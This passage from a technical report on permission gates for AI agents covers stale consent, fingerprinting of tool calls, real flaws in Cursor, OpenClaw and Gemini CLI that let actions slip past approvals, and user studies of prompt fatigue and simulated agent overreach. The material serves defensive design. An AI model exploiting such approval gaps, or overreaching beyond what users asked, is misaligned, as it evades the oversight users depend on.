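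In the mailing-list example, the dry run replaces the list's name with the 12 addresses, and the user approves sending the report to those people. If the list has 13 members when the message is ready, the new effect is broader than the approved one, so EffectGuard does not send the message on the old approval. If one of the original 12 has left instead, the message can go to the remaining 11 without another prompt. EffectGuard uses the same kind of containment check as ConLeash but applies it to the action's result.

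The paper tested EffectGuard on 1,377 valid tool calls proposed by real language models in four simulated settings. When approval covered the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals (about 107) had an unsafe effect broader than the user had approved. EffectGuard allowed none of these and blocked no harmless proposals.

Two simpler methods did worse. *Snapshot locking* ties the approval to the state of the data at the time of approval. It also prevented every unsafe effect, but it blocked harmless actions whose effects had not become broader. The other method replaces names in the arguments with concrete values before asking the user, such as replacing a list's name with its members' addresses. It worked well where it could be used, but that was only 49.0% of cases. It still allowed unsafe effects when a reference changed to point to something else or the software filled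 in a missing argument.

The paper built its settings to study stale consent, so the 7.8% does not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary offices. The comparison between methods is more informative, as is the finding that tools accepting changeable references created substantially more opportunities for stale consent than tools requiring concrete values. A developer can therefore reduce the problem without new approval software, for instance by giving the agent an email tool that accepts only individual addresses.

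Stale consent is especially dangerous with lasting grants, so a first-time-action gate could store the resolved effect, such as the actual list of recipients, as the grant. The agent could then send next month's report to the project team without asking again, as long as the members were the same, but it would need new approval if anyone had joined.

The recheck has to happen shortly before the effect becomes permanent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studies this moment in general and notes that an agent may act on evidence of permission that is no longer valid. Someone could still join the mailing list between EffectGuard's check and the moment the message is sent. The email tool can close this gap by sending to the addresses it has just checked, without looking up the list again.

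### Actions that cannot be dry-run

Many actions have no reliable dry run. A third-party booking page may not show the final price until the agent has paid. A script's behavior may depend on what it finds when it runs, and nobody can preview how a client will react to an email.

A developer can sometimes use a prediction of a call's effect instead. The system in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) accepts either a predicted effect or one from a dry run, and compares it with limits drawn from the user's request, such as which records the agent may touch and how many. If the call doesn't fit those limits, the system refuses it or asks for clarification. A prediction may be wrong, so it is a poor basis for a lasting grant. The developer could run a script on a copy of the files inside a sandbox and show the user what changed, but the real run may differ if the script depends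 on the time or a remote server.

The same system can save some new items as drafts instead of completing them. For email, this lets the user see the exact message and recipients before sending. The paper warns that a draft that doesn't match the user's request still counts as a failure, because it persists after the system accepts it. A busy user might find it a week later, assume they had checked it, and send it.

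If nobody can predict the effect, the user may still be able to limit it. When the final amount of a payment is unknown, EU rules tie the customer's authentication to the maximum amount the customer has agreed to. An agent ordering a taxi could likewise ask for permission to spend up to $40. The payment service must enforce the limit, because the gate cannot control the price once the journey has begun.

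If none of these methods works, the agent should ask the user every time, because a script the user approved once may do something different next month.

Sometimes an action's effect is unknown even after the agent has acted. If the connection fails while the agent is paying an invoice, the payment may or may not have gone through, and a gate with a matching grant would let the agent pay again. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, avoids this by recording each call before making it, which makes a single-use action unavailable from then on. If the result is unknown, the record stays and the system does not retry automatically, so someone has to check the bank statement before the payment is retried.

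## What happens when the fingerprint is computed wrongly

A bug in the software that computes the fingerprint can make the gate fail even when the designer has chosen the right details to include. It may make a new action look already granted (a false match) or a granted action look new (false novelty).

A false match is hard to notice. The user sees no prompt, just as when the gate correctly recognizes an approved action, and the log records an ordinary action under an existing grant. Suppose a bug makes the office agent's gate treat every recipient as Ana. Once the user has approved an email to Ana, the agent can write to anyone without asking, and the user may not find out until an unintended recipient replies.

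False novelty is much easier to notice, because a user who is asked about Ana on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday knows something is wrong and can report it. One needless prompt does little harm, but after many the user may approve without reading or turn the gate off. Users complain about needless prompts and rarely notice missing ones, so developers probably hear far more requests to loosen the matching than to tighten it.

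### How each error weakens the gate

A false match lowers *q*, the share of harmful actions that the gate asks about. If 300 of 1,000 harmful actions would produce a prompt with a correct fingerprint, and a bug makes 100 of those 300 match existing grants, *q* falls from 0.3 to 0.2. With *c*, the share of these prompts that the user refuses, at 0.136, the user refuses about 27 harmful actions instead of 41. This assumes that the bug affects harmful actions at random. An attacker who knows about the bug can choose only actions that falsely match a grant, which brings *q* close to zero.

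False novelty mainly affects *c*, the chance that the user refuses a harmful action when asked. If fingerprints never match, the gate asks about every action, including the office agent's duplicate payment, so *q* is 1. This gate would stop more harm than a working one if *c* stayed the same, but a user who has approved 200 harmless emails this month is unlikely to read the next prompt carefully. If *c* dropped to 0.02 (an illustrative figure), the gate would stop only 20 of the 1,000 harmful actions, about half as many as the working gate.

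A false match does the most damage when no security boundary behind the gate limits the harm. Tools that send emails or make payments often lack such a boundary, so their fingerprints deserve the most careful testing.

### Three small errors and their repairs

Suppose a developer writes a gate that reads the recipient from a field called "to", but the email tool calls that field "recipient". The gate finds nothing under "to" and uses an empty value:

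```
send_email(recipient = "Ana")   →   "send_email" + ""
send_email(recipient = "Lee")   →   "send_email" + ""
```

If the fingerprint leaves out the recipient, two calls that differ only in recipient have the same fingerprint, so one approval covers every recipient. A similar error can appear long after the gate is finished, for instance if a new version of the tool adds a field for people who receive a copy and the fingerprint doesn't include it.

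The repair is to give each tool a list of the fields it accepts, with the type of value each field holds and whether the fingerprint includes it. The gate refuses a call that lacks a required field or contains one not on the list. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) use such lists in ASU, an approval program they built as a reference design and describe in *Approve What, Exactly?*. ASU denies a call with an unknown argument. If a tool has no list, ASU asks the user every time and marks the prompt to show why.

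A different mistake is to join the fields without marking where each one ends. Suppose a payment tool takes a supplier and an invoice number, and the gate strings them together after the tool's name:

```
pay("AB", "1")   →   "payAB1"
pay("A", "B1")   →   "payAB1"
```

If the fingerprint joins the supplier's name and the invoice number without a separator, the user's approval to pay supplier AB's invoice 1 also covers supplier A's invoice B1, because both become "AB1". Hashing the joined text does not help, because identical text always has the same hash. Putting a comma between the fields works only until a supplier's name contains a comma.

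JSON, the text format that most tool calls already use, avoids this problem. It labels each field, puts text in quotation marks, and has a special way to write a quotation mark that belongs to the text itself:

```
{"invoice":"1","payee":"AB","tool":"pay"}
{"invoice":"B1","payee":"A","tool":"pay"}
```

Kodathala and colleagues use a JSON object instead of joined text for this reason. Developers who don't want to use JSON can use a hash function designed to take several separate values, such as SequenceHash from the security company Trail of Bits.

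The third mistake causes false novelty. Here the agent sends the same kind of email to Ana twice:

```
{"tool":"send_email","to":"Ana","time":"09:00"}
{"to":"Ana","tool":"send_email","time":"09:05"}
```

If two calls list their fields in a different order or contain different times, their fingerprints differ, so the second call doesn't match the grant from the first. Before computing the fingerprint, the gate should put the fields in a fixed order and leave out anything that changes with every call, such as a time or a request number.

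The record of a one-time approval should include the issue and expiry times. ASU hashes them with the call, which is harmless because the approval covers only that call. If the user ticks "allow similar", ASU builds a separate grant from the approved call. The grant fixes every argument except those it explicitly leaves open within a limit, such as an amount up to a cap or a message up to a certain length. It always fixes recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses.

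### A standard way to write the fields

Developers don't need to invent their own rules for ordering and formatting JSON. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which gives each piece of JSON data a single written form. Software that follows the scheme does four things:

- It removes the spaces between elements.
- It writes each number in a fixed form, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002.
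- It sorts the fields by name, including those inside other fields, but keeps lists in their original order.
- It converts the result to bytes using UTF-8, the usual encoding for text.

The scheme forbids two fields with the same name in one object. Without this rule, the program that checks a call might read one of the two values while the tool uses the other. Software must also stop with an error on any value that JSON cannot represent, such as infinity.

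The office agent's gate could then compute a fingerprint like this:

```
fields = {
    "rule_version": 3,
    "tool": "send_email",
    "to": ["ana@example.com"],
    "attachments": []
}
fingerprint = SHA-256(JCS(fields))
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, which ASU also uses. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 value, so in practice two fingerprints match only if the encoded fields are identical. A simple checksum meant for catching transmission errors is not good enough, because someone can construct a second input with the same value.

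JCS handles numbers in a format that is exact for whole numbers only up to 9,007,199,254,740,991. Beyond that, it may round two different numbers to the same value. For example, account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both become 9007199254740992, so they falsely match. RFC 8785, which defines JCS, recommends writing long numbers as text. JCS also leaves accented letters unchanged, although Unicode, the standard for representing characters, often has two ways to write the same letter. Two versions of a name may therefore look identical on the screen but have different fingerprints. RFC 8785 is an informational document, not an official Internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it.

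The scheme also doesn't account for what the data means. An email to Ana and Ben reaches the same people as one to Ben and Ana, but JCS preserves the order of a list, so the fingerprints differ. The developer has to sort the recipients before encoding them. ASU makes several adjustments of this kind, including converting email addresses to lower case and writing file paths in full.

Each of these adjustments treats two versions of something as equivalent, which causes a false match if they aren't. Converting email addresses to lower case is rarely a problem. ASU's rule for web addresses is riskier, because it keeps only the protocol, host, port and path. It leaves out the part after a question mark, which can carry data to the website. Two requests that send different data to the same page would look the same, unless the gate recorded the data as a separate field.

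Careful encoding takes very little time. On a laptop, ASU took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to process a call that needed approval, not counting network delays or the user's decision.

### Errors in released products

The coding tool Cursor had a false match in how it approved MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to an agent. A project's configuration file specifies how Cursor starts each server. Until version 1.3, a user who had approved a server did not see another prompt if someone changed its definition in that file, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Cursor tied the approval only to the server's name. Since version 1.3, any change to the definition triggers a new prompt.

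Other people can often edit such a file. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) quotes Cursor's warning that the file might be in a shared repository. The catalogue entry lists two severity scores for the flaw, 7.2 out of 10 from Cursor's advisory and 8.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The second is higher because it is based on an attacker needing less access beforehand.

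The Cursor flaw resembles stale consent, in which an action's effect changes although its fingerprint is correct, but it is much easier to fix. The mailing list in the earlier example belongs to another service and can change at any moment, whereas Cursor had the server's definition in a local file and could compare it with the version the user approved. With this fix, a colleague's harmless update also causes a prompt, but the prompt is not false novelty because the user has not yet seen the new definition.

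OpenClaw made a similar mistake with commands. A *wrapper* is a small program that starts another program under special conditions, such as a time limit. If a user chose to always allow a command that began with a wrapper, OpenClaw could store the approval for the wrapper instead of the program it started. The same wrapper could then start a different program without a prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29607* (2026) rates the flaw as medium severity.

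OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.22, according to OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026). It now stores the location of the inner program for five common wrappers. If it can't safely determine which program a wrapper will start, it fails closed. OpenClaw advised users who couldn't upgrade immediately to require approval for every command or to block all commands.

Related repairs followed:

- Version 2026.2.23 fixed a mismatch between the check and the execution. OpenClaw's policy code could interpret a wrapped command as one program while the computer ran another, according to OSV's *GHSA-796m-2973-wc5q* (2026). Both now use the same prepared list of arguments.
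- Version 2026.3.28 fixed another case in which a lasting approval covered a program that launches others instead of the program it launched, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41380* (2026). This flaw received a high severity rating.
- Version 2026.4.22 fixed several flaws, including an incomplete list of inputs that the command check should have rejected, according to The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026).

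Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, also matched commands too loosely against the user's approved list until a July 2025 update, according to SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration*. Google responded that the product's security model centres on sandboxing, but the sandbox was off by default, and Google relied on a permanent warning in red text to tell users so.

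### Why adding exceptions does not finish the job

The OpenClaw repairs have a common cause. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the component they affected. The component that decides whether a command may run accounted for 77 of them (16.4%). In February, it accounted for 46 of 190 (24.2%). Its share fell because reports about other components increased faster.

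These counts partly reflect how many people were looking for flaws and how they labelled what they found. OpenClaw says that GitHub showed 109 reports marked critical, of which it had closed 95 as invalid. Not all of the 77 advisories involve false matches, either. The code is better evidence than the counts. Suwansathit and colleagues compared the program before and after several repairs. They traced three flaws, which OpenClaw fixed separately between 22 and 24 February, to the same assumption that software can identify a command by analysing its text.

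The text of a command does not reliably show what the command will do. The shell, the program that interprets commands, may rearrange the text before running anything. The command may name a wrapper, which is a program that runs another program, and many options have both long and short spellings. A developer can add an exception for each known case, but the next wrapper or spelling will need another. One of the February repairs required a new module because the original code was written as if every kind of wrapper were already known.

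Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that the gate interpret a command as the shell would, instead of checking it against a longer list of forbidden text. This would prevent many errors, but it is difficult to do completely because what a command does can depend on the user's installed programs, their configuration, and the contents of files. Some of the proposed measures, such as recognising particular wrappers, also rely on lists that someone must keep up to date.

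If the gate lets through commands that are missing from its lists, every gap in those lists is a possible false match. If it asks or refuses instead, a gap means an extra prompt for the user. OpenClaw has moved towards this safer rule. According to *exec approvals advanced*, OpenClaw does not automatically save a lasting approval when it cannot safely unwrap a command. For a short list of programs that may run without individual approval, it rejects unknown options and ambiguous abbreviations.

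OpenClaw also has an optional strict setting for commands that contain program code. It requires the user to approve each such command, even if they have already approved the program that runs the code, and choosing "always allow" does not create a lasting approval. This seems sensible, because a user who approves one piece of code has learned nothing about the next.

Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by giving the agent narrower tools. A tool that runs a project's tests and accepts no other instructions needs only its name and the project's folder in its fingerprint. For shell commands, ASU uses a list of separate arguments instead of one line of text, so it is clear where each argument begins. The list still doesn't show what a program will do, so ASU flags commands that contain code.

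### Running the action the user approved

Even a correct fingerprint is useless if the software runs something else. This can happen if the gate reads the agent's request to compute the fingerprint and the tool later reads the request again with different rules. A safer design reads the request once, turns it into a structured object, and uses that object for everything that follows:

```
action = parse(request)
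f = fingerprint(action)
check f against the grants, or show action to the user
execute(action)
```

Nothing after the first line uses the original request. If the parser misreads the request, the tool will carry out the misread version. This may not be what the agent intended, but it is the same version the gate checked and the user saw.

OpenClaw works this way when it sends a command to another machine. According to OpenClaw, the software on that machine prepares a plan containing the command and its folder, which is stored in the approval record. If the agent's side changes the command, folder or session after requesting approval, OpenClaw rejects the request. The same approach suits business software where approval may take hours. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes saving the complete call, including the records it refers to, and resuming from the saved copy once someone approves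 it. The agent can work on other tasks while it waits.

ASU limits the agent's role more strictly. After the user approves, the agent sends only the approval's ID number, and ASU executes its own stored copy of the call. If the agent sends the arguments again and they differ from the stored ones, ASU runs nothing.

Software that operates a website can't always control execution so closely, because the website's own code prepares the final request. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) therefore adds a check just before the browser sends the request. The program records the recipient and amount when the user approves a payment, then compares them with the outgoing values to detect any change made after the user's click. The comparison covers only those two values, so a shop order would also need a check on the delivery address.

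Mismatches between what a program checks and what it later does seem to be common in practice. Trail of Bits repeatedly found them in a separate 2026 audit of OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

If the software can't compute a reliable fingerprint for a request, it should refuse the request, as OpenClaw does when it can't identify the file a command will run. OpenClaw recommends running such commands in a sandbox or on a separate machine, since neither depends on identifying the command correctly.

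### Showing the user the whole action

The prompt should come from the same object as the fingerprint. If the agent writes the prompt's text, the user approves a description, which may be wrong. ASU creates its prompts from the stored call and follows several rules:

- The title names every recipient, account, web address and file path.
- Text values appear in quotation marks, so that the word "true" looks different from a yes-or-no setting.
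- Invisible characters appear as visible codes, and long runs of blank characters appear as a count.
- Long values are shortened, with a warning and a button to show the rest.
- The agent's own explanation is hidden until the user opens it, and carries a label saying that it is untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues also test that calls with different fingerprints produce different prompts. Otherwise, a user might see the same prompt for two different payments.

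A prompt for a lasting grant should also state which later actions the approval will cover, such as future emails to Ana with any text and any attachment. This line would also expose some bugs, because a prompt to allow "email to" followed by a blank would look wrong to almost anyone.

### When the rule changes

Fixing the fingerprint rule does not automatically fix the grants that users gave under the old one. Suppose the office agent's gate used to leave recipients out of the fingerprint, and the user approved an email to Ana. If the developer corrects the rule but the gate still accepts old grants, the agent may still email anyone without asking.

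The simplest solution is to include a version number in the fingerprint, like the "rule_version" field in the earlier example. When the developer changes the rule and raises the number, no old grant matches and the gate prompts the user again. ASU's records and signed approvals include version numbers. OpenClaw took a similar approach when it deactivated old grants that were not tied to a folder.

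OpenClaw's advisory on the wrapper flaw describes a change to what the program saves, but does not mention removing approvals saved by earlier versions. Users who had permanently approved commands before upgrading would have been wise to check their saved approvals and delete any entry for a wrapper.

A new version has the disadvantage of causing many prompts at once. A user whose agent writes to 25 people would have to approve all 25 again, perhaps in one morning, and might not read the prompts carefully. The developer can reduce the number of prompts by storing the originally approved action with each grant. The software can then compute a new fingerprint from that action, which the user has at least seen, and cancel everything else the old grant would have covered. OpenClaw's approval file already stores the text of the command that created each entry.

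Converting old grants is safe only if the stored information still means the same thing. OpenClaw once let owners list, by username, the Telegram users who could give the agent instructions. Because a Telegram username can pass from one person to another, OpenClaw switched to the permanent number that Telegram assigns to each account. It also provided a repair tool that replaces each listed username with the number of whichever account holds it on the day of the repair. Suwansathit and colleagues note that this keeps existing settings working. But if the username has changed hands since the owner added it, the tool records the new holder's number, and the wrong person keeps the access.

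### Testing the fingerprint

A developer should test pairs of actions, because a fingerprint is right or wrong only in comparison with another. Some pairs must have different fingerprints and others must match. For the office agent, with a fingerprint that covers recipients, the names of attachments and the details of payments, the tests could include these:

| Pair of actions | Fingerprints should |
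|---|---|
| Email Ana; email Lee | Differ |
| Email Ana; email Ana with a copy to Lee | Differ |
| Email Ana the budget; email Ana the payroll | Differ |
| Pay supplier AB's invoice 1; pay supplier A's invoice B1 | Differ |
| Pay account 9007199254740992; pay account 9007199254740993 | Differ |
| The same email, with its fields in another order | Match |
| The same email, an hour later | Match |
| Email Ana and Ben; email Ben and Ana | Match |

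Hand-written pairs cover only the mistakes the developer has thought of. A program can generate many more by changing one field of a valid call at a time, then check that the fingerprint changes each time. The developer keeps a list of the fields that the fingerprint ignores on purpose, such as the message text. If a new version of the email tool adds a field for copied recipients, the test fails until someone either includes the field in the fingerprint or adds it to the list.

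The tests should also compare how the gate interprets a command with what the computer runs, because testing the fingerprint alone would miss a mismatch between them. OpenClaw added tests of this kind, using example commands, with its 2.23 repair.

Passing tests are of little use if they check for the wrong result. Before OpenClaw stopped accepting Telegram usernames, one of its tests checked that a message from a listed username could get through. The test passed, and developers regarded the behaviour as a feature. The fix reversed the test's expected result, so it now checks that a username alone is not enough. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that in a similar case, in the chat service Nextcloud Talk, the tests showed that matching by name worked but not that it was safe. A developer can reduce this risk by deciding the expected result for each pair before looking at the code, based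 on what the user would think they had approved.

Testing will miss some errors, but users can look for false matches if the agent records which action matched which grant. OpenClaw stores the most recent command that matched each entry in its approval list, along with the time. A user who checks such a list once a month can notice that an approval for running tests was last used for something else.

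## How well people answer the prompts

A correct fingerprint only ensures that the user sees a prompt. The gate then stops a harmful action only if the user refuses it, which happens with probability *c*. The calculations so far used *c* = 0.136, from an experiment by Anthropic. Other experiments have found values of up to 0.76.

### One dangerous prompt in a working session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor in 2026 and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved.

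Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the reviewer stopped alone.

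Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command. The decline is consistent with fatigue, but the experiment does not prove that the prompts caused it.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. Developers whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was turning the reviewer on by default. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its reviewer blocked in this experiment.

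### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because if 99 prompts in 100 were for harmless commands, a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably routine.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts a task, so they are clearly willing to say no. But they have more reasons to reject a plan than to reject a command. A plan may be clumsy, or Claude may have misunderstood the request, while a command to run the tests is usually fine.

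Rules that users write for themselves are more worrying. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, including code that deletes files or starts other programs, so the rule in effect allows anything. A fingerprint that contains only the tool's name has the same weakness.

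These rules would also let commands bypass the automated reviewer, because Claude Code normally checks a user's rules first. In auto mode, which uses the reviewer, Claude Code therefore ignores rules broad enough to allow any code. It leaves the settings file unchanged and applies the rules again when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, still work in auto mode. In its earlier account of the design, Anthropic admits that its list of overly broad rules will always be incomplete.

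### Rules written in advance

Users might make better decisions if they set rules calmly beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

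Yan compared three permission designs. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had decided in advance which actions needed a prompt. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model decides when to ask | User's own rules |
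|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Yan found that the group with rules saw fewer prompts but blocked less overreach than the group that judged every action. The difference in overreach blocked was 20.1 percentage points after adjusting for differences between actions (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). After counting the time spent writing the rules, the time saved was too small to be reliable.

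Most rules left the decision to a later prompt: participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and 15 ran automatically. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone in this group had answered "never" and later saw a prompt for a matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

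Yan could not determine why people with rules approved more of what they saw. Their "never" rules had already removed some actions, so the prompts they received were not a random selection. But the rules group also blocked less overreach in total, even counting everything its "never" rules stopped. Yan had recruited extra people for this group alone, which weakens the random assignment, although the gap was larger (25 points) among the people recruited before that.

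Approving overreach was not always a mistake. In the group that judged every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, and many real users would welcome that call. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Yan counted both actions as overreach because the user had not asked for either.

### Why the refusal rates differ

Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreach when asked about every action, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. Technical skill probably doesn't explain the difference, since Anthropic's testers were professionals and Yan had excluded people who worked in software.

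The share of bad prompts may matter more. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command, in some cases after dozens of harmless ones. Yan's participants also only had to supervise the assistant, while the testers were trying to finish coding work. And anyone can see that nobody requested a $25 lounge pass, but a shell command may take some effort to understand.

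In a November 2026 experiment, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues isolated the effect of the information in the prompt. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

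Each participant used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

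Giving people more information helped a good deal, though it doubled the time per decision and people refused slightly more safe actions. It is less certain that the sentence about the combined effect helped, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance and each kind of prompt had only 20 participants. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

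These refusal rates change how often a gate should ask. In the earlier payment example, a prompt was worthwhile for losses above about $3,700 when users refused 13.6% of unwanted payments. If they refuse 60%, the threshold falls to about $830. If they refuse only 5%, as testers did late in long sessions, it rises to $10,000.

A designer should probably assume a value nearer to Anthropic's, because in ordinary use harmful actions are rare and the user is busy with something else. Users might answer better if an office agent showed them a few clear prompts a day, but nobody has measured refusals under those conditions.

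### When approval becomes a habit

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

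People relaxed more about some requests than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. These figures are self-reported, so people may have overstated how carefully they check.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, suggests that people who review their agents' code carefully are not necessarily careful when approving actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others.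 This second gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied how people's approvals changed over time, though in code review and not permission prompts. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had proposed. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate for this code rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer detailed comments. Their approval of code by humans fell over the same period. Reviewers may have approved more partly because they learned which agents did good work, but the drop in comments fits the paper's explanation that they were inspecting less.

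Unclear prompts and frequent prompts can both lead users to allow harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31, the prompt had not made the effect clear, for example because it showed only a short command that started a script, and not what the script would do. Some reports fell into both groups.

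Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference, because the user may be tired or facing a deadline. This is a problem for programs that learn from past answers, like the permission predictor that Wu and colleagues trained on choices made in a study. If the training data came from people clicking through prompts in a hurry, the program would learn to approve requests they had not read.

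This problem is even worse for a first-time-action gate, because a single hurried approval can grant lasting permission. Some people choose the broadest option because they are tired of prompts. When Li and colleagues screened the 16 participants in their ConLeash study, 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

Yan suggests waiting for a pattern and then asking the user to confirm it. After the user approves several emails to Ana, the software could propose a rule allowing emails to her, while still asking about new recipients. The user would see a few more prompts at the start, but would have to approve the lasting permission as a separate decision.

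### Does the first answer hold later?

Even a careful answer may not suit the next case. The best evidence comes from phones, because Android also prompts users for permission on first use. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) studied 131 people who carried phones running a modified version of Android for an average of 32 days.

About once a day, the phone selected a recent occasion when an app had used sensitive data, and the participant said whether they would have allowed it. The answers did not affect the app. The researchers collected 4,224 answers, and participants wanted to deny 60% of the requests.

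The researchers then worked out what a first-use rule would have done. They took a participant's first answer for each combination of app and permission, applied it to later requests with the same combination, and compared the result with what the participant said at the time. The rule matched in about 84% of cases for the typical participant. It allowed something the person wanted to deny in a median of 6.6% of cases and denied something they wanted to allow in 5.0%. (These are separate medians, so they need not add up to the overall error rate.)

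The average combines two very different groups. About half the participants, whom the researchers call Defaulters, allowed or denied almost everything, so their first answer predicted the rest well. The others, called Contextuals, varied their answers, for instance according to whether they were using the app at the time. Their first answer correctly predicted later ones only 64% of the time.

A more detailed fingerprint barely improved these results:

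| What has to match an earlier request | Accuracy, all participants | Accuracy, Contextuals | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 82.1% | 58.0% | 3.8 |
| App | 83.3% | 64.3% | 9.1 |
| App and permission (Android's rule) | 84.6% | 64.5% | 12.3 |
| App, permission and whether the app is visible | 83.3% | 64.3% | 15.8 |
| App in use, permission and whether the requesting app is visible | 84.6% | 66.7% | 16.9 |

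Wijesekera and colleagues consider even these figures optimistic because they counted only requests that revealed sensitive data. A real phone may show its first prompt for a harmless check and then apply the answer to a later request for the user's location. But denying a request in the study had no consequences for participants, so they may have denied more than they would on a phone that enforced their answers.

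The figures do not transfer directly to agents. A phone app's location requests are fairly similar to one another, while an office agent's emails to Ana may contain anything from a lunch invitation to the payroll, so a user's first answer is probably a worse guide to later ones. But a developer can let an agent's gate use details that the Android rules lacked, such as which file is attached, and those details may predict the user's answer better than whether an app is visible.

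In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways of involving users in an agent's permissions. One of its assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Brigham and colleagues tested six designs and found that none was best in every situation. Their users were simulated, with assumed habits that included fatigue, so the results don't measure how often real people answer well.

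### What fewer prompts might achieve

No published experiment appears to have tested a first-time-action gate for agents with users and measured which harmful actions they refuse. The ConLeash study comes closest, but it did not report refusals. The case for the gate therefore rests on the inference that if people read less carefully after many prompts, showing them fewer should keep them more attentive.

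Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much this could help. Suppose a gate that asks about every action wears users down until they refuse only 5% of harmful ones. A first-time gate shows so few prompts that users stay at the early-session rate of 17%, but it asks only about the share *q* of harmful actions that look new. For every 1,000 harmful actions:

```
ask every time:   1,000 × 0.05      =  50 stopped
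ask first time:   1,000 × q × 0.17  = 170q stopped
```

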